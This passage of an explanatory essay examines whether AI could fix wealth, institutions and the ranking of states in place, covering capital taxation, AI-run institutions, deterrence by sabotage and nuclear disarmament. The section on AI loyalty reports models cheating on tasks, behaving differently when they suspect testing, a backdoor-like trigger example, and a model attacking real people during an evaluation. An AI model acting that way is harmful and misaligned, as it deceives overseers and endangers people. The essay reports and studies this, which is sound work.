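If AI replaced well-paid professionals, this group would lose its salaries but, unlike most workers, keep an income from shares. It might then side with other owners against higher taxes on capital. The figures cover the whole period since the 1980s, when a high salary was still a common route into the upper class, and they don't yet show that AI has closed that route.

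### Whether voters could share the gains

People without capital could still vote to tax it. Alexander thinks this quite likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth might not tolerate immortal ones who did no work. Trammell and Patel agree that full automation would make redistribution easier in some ways while democracy lasted. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

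Laine is more pessimistic. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large reductions in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague. He also expects that governments racing to build AI will court investors instead of taxing them. The one exception he allows is a new political movement, whose members would have plenty of time for politics because nobody would have a job.

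Owners could also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would take more than eight years to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At 100% a year, it would take seven months. Robot factories would also be easier to move than ordinary ones, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel therefore want a high, progressive global tax on capital, but admit that governments would find it hard to agree on one.

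Albrecht thinks even a global tax could hurt workers while wages still mattered. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax means investments must earn 8% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. Zvi answers that the government can give workers the revenue, and that even a very small tax would raise a lot of money in an economy as rich as the one Trammell and Patel describe. Both points can be true, but the size and timing of the tax matter, because a heavy tax introduced while most people still had jobs could lower their pay by more than they received in payments.

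Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value. Trammell and Ho point to pensioners and disabled people to argue that no law of nature makes such support impossible. But pensioners have advantages that a jobless majority would lack. Most paid taxes for decades, and the workers who now pay for pensions expect to receive them too.

Trammell and Ho also compare how much control different schemes would give people. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians. With a state investment fund, the government can also vote as a shareholder and collect profits from companies that move abroad. If the government gives people their own shares, they can vote at company meetings and receive the profits directly. In the scheme that gives people the most control, each citizen could own some machines and a switch to turn them off, and using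 the switch would work much like a strike.

A switch would restore the kind of leverage the dockworkers had, but it would also let an angry minority or a hacker shut down something others needed to survive. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to illustrate the principle. A government would have to introduce such a scheme while citizens still had enough influence to demand it.

### New fortunes and insecure owners

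Today's rich might lose their position even if the poor never gained leverage. When AI makes work cheap, whatever is still scarce becomes more valuable. That could be computer chips, electricity, rare minerals or permission to build a power station, and the people who hold these were not always rich before. Nvidia was known mainly for video game graphics until AI developers needed its chips, and then became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

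New bottlenecks would keep shifting wealth, but mostly among people who already had some capital. Someone with no money could not buy a mine or a power station, however well they predicted demand. This objection therefore gives reason to doubt that the richest people would stay the richest, but much less reason to doubt that poor people would stay poor.

Alexander describes how a basic income could create another new gap, based on age and thrift. In his deliberately extreme example, everyone receives $50,000 a year and money grows a thousandfold in the first year after a sudden leap in AI. A person who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later. People born afterwards would start far behind those who had been saving since the beginning, including many who had once been poor.

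Ownership also depends on a government to enforce it. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), argues that the rich would be no safer than anyone else once machines did all the work. They would not run the factories, staff the government or fight its wars. In a serious war, the government could take over their companies, and the AI would keep working for its new owner. Borretti thinks governments would also lose a reason they have today to respect property, which is that people invest and work less if they expect the state to take the results.

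Oil again offers a partial comparison. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, in October 2003, and state-owned Rosneft ended up with most of his oil company's fields. The wells could keep producing without his cooperation. But Russia let many other billionaires keep their wealth as long as they stayed loyal, so a government that can dispossess owners may prefer to keep them dependent.

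Borretti assumes that the rich have little political power of their own, which he admits is the main point of disagreement. Owners can fund election campaigns, buy newspapers and take government posts, and they might gain control of the state this way before it turned on them. If the people running the government were also the largest owners, only rivals within the same group could expropriate them.

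He also argues that officials would lose control, since a government that waited for human decisions would lose wars to one that let AI decide. Zvi doubts that human property rights would survive if AI systems became far more capable than their owners, and notes that AIs allowed to own capital might eventually hold most of it. In either case, a large shareholding at the start of the transition would be poor protection. People who joined an AI company to escape the underclass would stay rich only as long as the government and its machines honoured their shares.

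## Whether institutions run by AI could outlast their founders

Shares, constitutions and standing orders to an army have force only while later people honour them. Even a ruler who no longer needed soldiers or workers would still die, and someone else would take over. Some writers argue that AI could remove this limit too, because a ruler could leave power to software that never ages.

### Why institutions drift

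An institution can keep its name, money and written rules long after it has stopped doing what its founders wanted, often because their successors want something else. Henry Ford's grandson resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that the charity was built on capitalist profits but hardly acknowledged this in anything it did.

A text's effect can also change without anyone editing it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation on trains. In 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in schools.

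Circumstances can force even loyal trustees to depart from a founder's instructions. Albert Barnes, an American art collector who died in 1951, left instructions that his paintings must stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. By the early 2000s the gallery was short of money. A judge let the trustees move the collection, and since 2012 it has hung in the city centre, in rooms that imitate the old ones.

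### Preserving a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI could stop such drift. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that founders could preserve a goal in full, AI could carry it out faithfully, and an already dominant institution could prevent anyone from disrupting it. The paper argues only that this would be feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

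Founders leave most of what they mean unwritten, so nobody can find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a mind instead of a text, either a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders. Later officials could start a fresh copy and ask it about new cases.

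Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of this mind in different places and replaces any lost copies at the end of each year. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing the goal would be about 1 in 100 million.

Most of this safety comes from replacing lost copies. Without replacements, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1% after one century and 94% after five.

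A similar method protects a mind while it is running. Engineers can split a computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass the most common answer to the next part. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it doubles when a computation grows from a million steps to a trillion.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of something that destroys all ten copies, such as a world war or a flaw in their shared software. The yearly risk is then at least 1 in 10,000 no matter how many copies exist. The goal would then have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

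Finnveden and colleagues accept that a large disaster could destroy many copies at once. They think natural disasters are a small danger, because AI with nuclear power could survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact and could eventually spread to other planets. The remaining dangers are deliberate attacks and flaws that the copies share.

Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. Suppose the founders tell an AI to protect a system of one vote per person, and people later learn to make digital copies of themselves. A candidate could win by copying supporters if copies can vote, but denying copies the vote may exclude most of the population. Stored copies of the founders' minds could report what the founders would have thought, but they would also reproduce the founders' prejudices.

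An institution's stored goals need loyal enforcers as well as good backups, because even a perfect copy has no power of its own. The Nazis, for example, never formally repealed Germany's democratic constitution of 1919, but they stopped obeying it.

### Carrying it out faithfully

AI systems that govern have to learn new facts, and learning may change their goals. Error correction cannot prevent this, because it catches only hardware faults, and these changes would result from correct processing.

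*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards. The institution could often restore its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. If a job required long experience, copies with less experience could supervise the system doing it. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give them the same facts in different orders. If the copies disagreed, something other than the facts had influenced them.

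Some arguments might keep destabilizing the AI systems however carefully the institution presented them. The institution could then keep its systems away from those arguments or, in the extreme case, forbid philosophy and halt technological progress. Even an incoherent set of values could survive if nobody were allowed to examine it.

The founders would also face an easier version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Companies today have to align systems that keep getting more capable while competing to release them. A dominant institution could keep using AI of roughly human ability, ban more capable systems and spend decades studying how its own worked.

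Testing would still miss some kinds of disloyalty. For example, a system might behave loyally until someone shows it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. The system can quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers can't find the factors, so they can't test how the system responds to them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system more closely whenever such an unusual input appears, and using tools to examine its internal computations.

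They consider this the least certain part of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. Loyal AI does all its essential work, so strikes and mutinies no longer threaten it, and it only has to stop people from actively attacking it.

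In the extreme case, an institution run by AI could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching everyone on Earth for a year at that price would cost about $700 trillion, around six times today's annual world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The bill would fall to about 2% of that output within ten years at the fastest rate, or to a similar level in about thirty years at the slowest.

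*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that far less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space. The paper is less certain about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a centralised world. Leaving out alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution, it rates it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

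This argument is about keeping dominance, not winning it, and it applies to more than one kind of political order. AI could block every coup and still let citizens vote out the government, which would freeze the rules of succession without protecting anyone's rank. A dictator could use the same methods to stay in power.

### MacAskill's wider list

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists AI-run institutions among seven developments that could make events this century affect the very distant future.

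| Development | How it could make power or values last |
|---|---|
| AI-run institutions | AI enforces a constitution, or a treaty between countries, for as long as it keeps running |
| Immortality | Rulers survive as software or in bodies that do not age |
| Designed successors | Rulers choose what new AI systems, and perhaps children, will want |
| Self-modification | People fix their own beliefs so that no evidence can change them |
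| Very advanced technology | Few inventions remain to upset the existing order, and better forecasts prevent blunders |
| Concentrated global power | No outside rival forces a change |
| Strong defence | Whoever holds territory can keep it, especially in space |

He illustrates immortality with a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Designed successors could make even surveillance unnecessary, because a dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of the regime would have no dissent to detect.

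Of the seven, strong defence most resembles the way deterrence froze borders. If attackers could never capture another group's star system, the groups that were strongest when settlement began could keep their shares indefinitely. They might still trade or give some away, but the first division would strongly influence every later one.

MacAskill is more concerned with lasting values than with lasting rulers or regimes. He thinks these developments are fairly likely, but is not confident that any of them will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18%. By his estimate, most of the uncertainty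 about the distant future would therefore remain in 2100.

### Buying more time

Rulers would not need perfect AI from the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

For a government to have a chance of lasting forever, its risk of losing power has to fall in each period, even though the periods get longer. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and keeps halving as the periods double. The government's chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. Whether the risk would keep halving depends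 on dangers that the rulers may not have met yet.

Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, gives another reason to expect lock-in eventually. A society that stays open to change has many chances to close, whereas one that closes may never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance of closing each decade, it would have a 63% chance of closing within a thousand years. But this would lead to lock-in only if closed societies can stay closed.

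### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the American economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. He was replying to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, in the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly, and that software can also last forever but "consistently rots".

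Software is a better comparison than firms, because a program can be restored to its original state and a firm can't. An old program may fail even when every bit of it is intact, because the computers and other programs around it have changed. A perfectly preserved institution would have the same problem. It would cope less and less well with a changing world if it never updated its AI, but updating the AI might cause the institution's goal to drift. A perfectly loyal AI trustee of the Barnes collection would still have had to choose between moving the paintings and running out of money.

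An institution could escape this dilemma by stopping the world from changing, but only if it controlled the world. Hanson thinks MacAskill offered only one scenario that might produce such control, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts this will happen. MacAskill's 2025 essay relies less on this scenario, since a coalition of allied countries could also become dominant, and a single country could lock in its own institutions without ruling the others. But a country with rivals can't safely stop developing its technology.

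To keep values from being frozen, MacAskill's book recommends a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices, with limits on how far one country or culture can outgrow the others. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce this could itself freeze values. He expects competition to make values converge too, but much more slowly.

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the one source of change that technology might not remove. Better technology can reduce ageing, natural disasters and disorder at home, but it doesn't stop another government from attacking. He thinks competition could still end if one country gained an enormous lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if attackers stood to lose too much.

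Even lasting competition could make the future predictable without anyone having planned it, because it could favour whoever worked hardest and fought most aggressively. Today's elites might not be the best competitors, so they would have no guarantee of a place in that future.

### How loyal AI is today

Present AI systems fall far short of what a founder would need. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that many properties that let people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

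Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reached a similar view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A founder would need the AI's purpose to carry over to situations nobody had foreseen.

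It would also be hard to show that an AI had such a purpose. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need to keep its total risk of failure to about 1 in 1.4 million a year. By a common rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure one can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below 3/n. The founders would therefore need more than four million years of operation without a failure to be that confident. They might simulate those years by running many copies in parallel, but the results would be reliable evidence only if the AI behaved in simulations as it did in reality.

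Current models often suspect that they are being tested. When UK AISI examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That alone does not show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's own investigators linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company published little about how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

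*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work within days and calls it very tentative.

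A model may also wrongly treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructed the incident and found that the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An AI guardian with this flaw could state its constitution perfectly and still violate it.

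The evidence on known faults is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten common failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these failures already had a public test, and no such test exists for hidden disloyalty.

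Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, though it lists the models' awareness of being tested among the limits of that judgement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, similarly thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

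None of this proves that a dominant institution with decades to spare would fail. But rulers who wanted to secure their position during a race between countries would have to trust whatever AI they had at the time. If it turned out to be disloyal, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to end up in control instead of people. The founders' hierarchy would then end, even if the new order lasted.

### Anthropic's founders

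Human founders already use company law to make their control last. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing that month, the company's structure gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company.

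The power of Anthropic's founders therefore does not depend on their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and can do so without losing the vote. An heir or a rich investor could buy a large part of the company and still have little say in running it.

The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If each founder had a 3% chance of leaving or dying in any year, independently of the others, the chance of reaching that point within about 33 years would be 50%. The trust's power has no end date, but people can amend it. Both arrangements rely on courts to enforce them and on legislators not to change the law.

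The limit on the founders' control depends on their having a normal human lifespan. If medicine stopped ageing, as MacAskill thinks it might, three founders who chose to stay could keep the vote indefinitely without changing the rules.

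## Whether the ranking of states would become fixed

The ranking of states could change even if every government kept control of its own country. Some writers on AI predict that the leading AI powers will hold each other in check, much as nuclear powers do, so that none can get far ahead. Others predict that one country will get so far ahead that it can disarm its nuclear rivals and change both the ranking and the borders.

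### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of the first prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to invent weapons that nobody else could resist. The threatened power would sabotage the project first, and if every government expected this, none would have much reason to try building superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other.

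A government might begin the sabotage by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks are feasible today because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most AI companies have poor security.

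The proposal differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | An attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch | A forbidden training run may look like an ordinary one |
| Threshold | Clear for a nuclear strike, vague for small attacks | Fully autonomous AI research, which may arrive gradually |
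| What the threat depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | A rival project that stays vulnerable |
| What the violator loses | Its cities | Its project, and more if the conflict spreads |

Hendrycks and Khoja reject some of these comparisons because MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. The saboteur acts before the rival has a decisive weapon, so it needs no second-strike capability, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran is much weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it.

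The punishment may also be too mild. In the earlier example of a land grab, a 0.4% risk of nuclear war was enough to deter the attacker, but losing a data centre is far less frightening. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues observe that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it. Suppose success is worth 100, the attempt costs 5 and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so the government should still try. Unless it feared some further punishment, only a chance of sabotage above 95% would deter it.

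Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a fair defence of the policy, but if sabotage only slows a government down, it may still reach superintelligence.

Other critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that a rival's progress is hard to see, and that a sudden advance could catch other states unprepared. David Abecassis adds that once AI conducted its own research, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that poor visibility would make any AI race dangerous, with or without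 MAIM.

The threshold is probably the harder problem. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps rising like this, no obvious event will mark when research becomes fully autonomous, and a foreign intelligence service will know less than the company does. Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has knocked out the US power grid.

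The arrangement could also become more dangerous with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by stealth or hacking, only the threat of a missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily, and to agree on inspections. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the superpowers developed procedures over decades to manage nuclear danger, and that similar procedures are still lacking for AI more advanced than people.

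Even if MAIM worked, it would not preserve the ranking of the leading states, because it would hold back whoever was in front and give those behind a chance to catch up. Countries too weak to sabotage anyone would have no say. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it would prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states could verify a more stable agreement.

### Promises that states could not break

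A country that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its neighbour, but nobody can make it keep that promise later, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could make commitments between states binding, including commitments to retaliate. For example, two governments might jointly build an AI that controlled some of each country's forces and used them against whichever government broke their treaty.

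Suppose two states hold 70% and 30% of their combined power, and both expect the split to be 90 to 10 in ten years. The weaker state has a reason to sabotage its rival now. If the stronger one could bind itself to give the weaker one 25% of everything the two later produced, both might prefer that to a war. The agreement would then freeze their ranking on terms that reflected their bargaining strength when they signed. Any state outside the treaty would have no such guarantee, much like the African and Asian kingdoms that Europe's empires conquered while respecting each other's colonies.

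Binding retaliation would also remove de Gaulle's doubt that America would risk nuclear war to protect its allies. An automatic system could protect even an uninhabited reef, because an attacker could no longer count on the defender deciding that the reef wasn't worth a nuclear war. The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, for a much larger attack. It was meant to trigger retaliation if the attack appeared to have killed the country's leaders.

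Automatic retaliation makes false alarms more dangerous. If two countries each had a system with a 0.1% chance a year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one accident in a century would be about 18%. A threat also deters only if the other side believes it, so a rival would need to inspect the AI closely enough to rule out hidden instructions, which nobody can do reliably with today's systems.

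Governments could use the same technology for extortion. One might bind itself to attack unless its neighbour gave up a province, but the neighbour might already have bound itself never to give way. The government that committed first would have the advantage, so there could be another race, this time to make commitments.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A country that wanted to overturn the ranking by force would first have to overcome its rivals' second-strike capability. It could try to destroy all their weapons at once, block the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed each method in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

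Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose most of its cities.

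AI makes missiles on trucks easier to find, because it is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. But the missiles' owners can hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

The attacker's main difficulty is finding all of its rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 50 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is only 61%. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker can also shoot down nine out of ten surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises to 95%. Combining several imperfect systems can therefore protect the attacker far better than any one of them could, although few leaders would accept a one in twenty chance of losing a city.

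Missile defence is also much harder against a large arsenal than a small one. It has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under half an hour, and decoys are cheaper to build than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

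Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to fire if Britain has been destroyed. AI-assisted hacking is the most uncertain part, since nobody outside governments knows how well military communication networks would resist it. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war.

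Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that deterrence will probably survive gradual progress in AI, because rivals will have time to respond, but they are less sure about a very sudden leap. Nuclear deterrents have had periods of weakness before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but the United States did not attack.

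Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses any spending contest. The defence would win that contest if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000.

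That example works only if prices fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's figures also suggest smaller savings at first. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Larger savings would also require cheaper components and factories. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper, because a $100,000 satellite part may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

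Nuclear states also differ in how well they could defend themselves. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that their nuclear weapons mainly give them time to build better weapons. China could probably use that time because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the post predicts that its economy and then its forces will become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

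Russia could fall in the ranking without being attacked or losing territory. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on an issue if Russia cares enough about it. Nuclear weapons could keep protecting Russia's territory while its influence elsewhere disappeared.

A reader of the post also warned that a ruler might find the loss of cities bearable if AI did all the work and could be restored from copies. The author agreed that automation could make governments less careful with civilians' lives, but he expected this to lead to reckless bargaining more than to deliberate nuclear war.

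States may also react before any of these weapons work. Pimpale expects a government that merely feared losing its deterrent to build more warheads and prepare to fire them at the first warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries accept when they bring AI into their nuclear forces. The leading state's rivals might therefore be most dangerous before its weapons can do what they fear.

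### How long leads last

Both predictions depend on how far ahead one country can get. The American nuclear monopoly, the closest precedent, lasted four years. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project.

The leading AI companies are American, and they keep their best models closed. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the day a public closed model first matched the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

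The lag has not grown steadily. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi ranked second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on another index when it was released in October.

Other measures show larger gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at more than half a year, which matters if states plan to sabotage each other's computers. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with secret questions. Some developers may have trained their models to do well on the public tests. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the real lead could be longer.

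The lead in AI often passes from one American company to another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index of general ability, with 169 points. Google had risen from 157 to 166 in about six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead on 9 November with 174, and eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. This suggests that a company cannot easily keep a lead. It is weaker evidence about countries, since all three companies are American.

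The American lead in chips is much larger and will probably last longer. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to a calculation from satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

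Export controls help maintain this lead, but some chips still reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks smuggling could explain the difference. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is more than five times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site. The United States has since tightened its rules.

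The United States has about seven times as much computing power, and its lead in public models is perhaps three to seven months. Either extra computing power helps less than one might expect, or much of the advantage leaks away.

### What would make a lead grow

A lead in AI would compound if better AI sped up its owner's research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree about how far this has gone. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code too, but that its progress had not significantly sped up. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors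 was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The October reports don't necessarily conflict, because producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% running and interpreting experiments. If AI reduced the coding time to nothing, research would go only 1.67 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to choose better experiments or need fewer of them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the previous trend, as one would expect if research were accelerating, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

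In a simple model, the leader's extra computing power adds 1.2 points a month to its lead, and the follower closes 20% of the gap each month by copying. If the leader's better AI also widens the gap by 5% a month, the lead settles at 1.2 ÷ (0.20 − 0.05) = 8 points. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models since January 2026, but the other numbers are invented. If the leader's AI widened the gap by 15% a month instead, the lead would settle at 24 points, and at 20% or more it would never stop growing.

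A small, stable gap between countries' AI is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. If AI's abilities doubled every year, a state with a three-month lead would have AI 19% more capable than its rival's. If they doubled every month, its AI would be eight times as capable.

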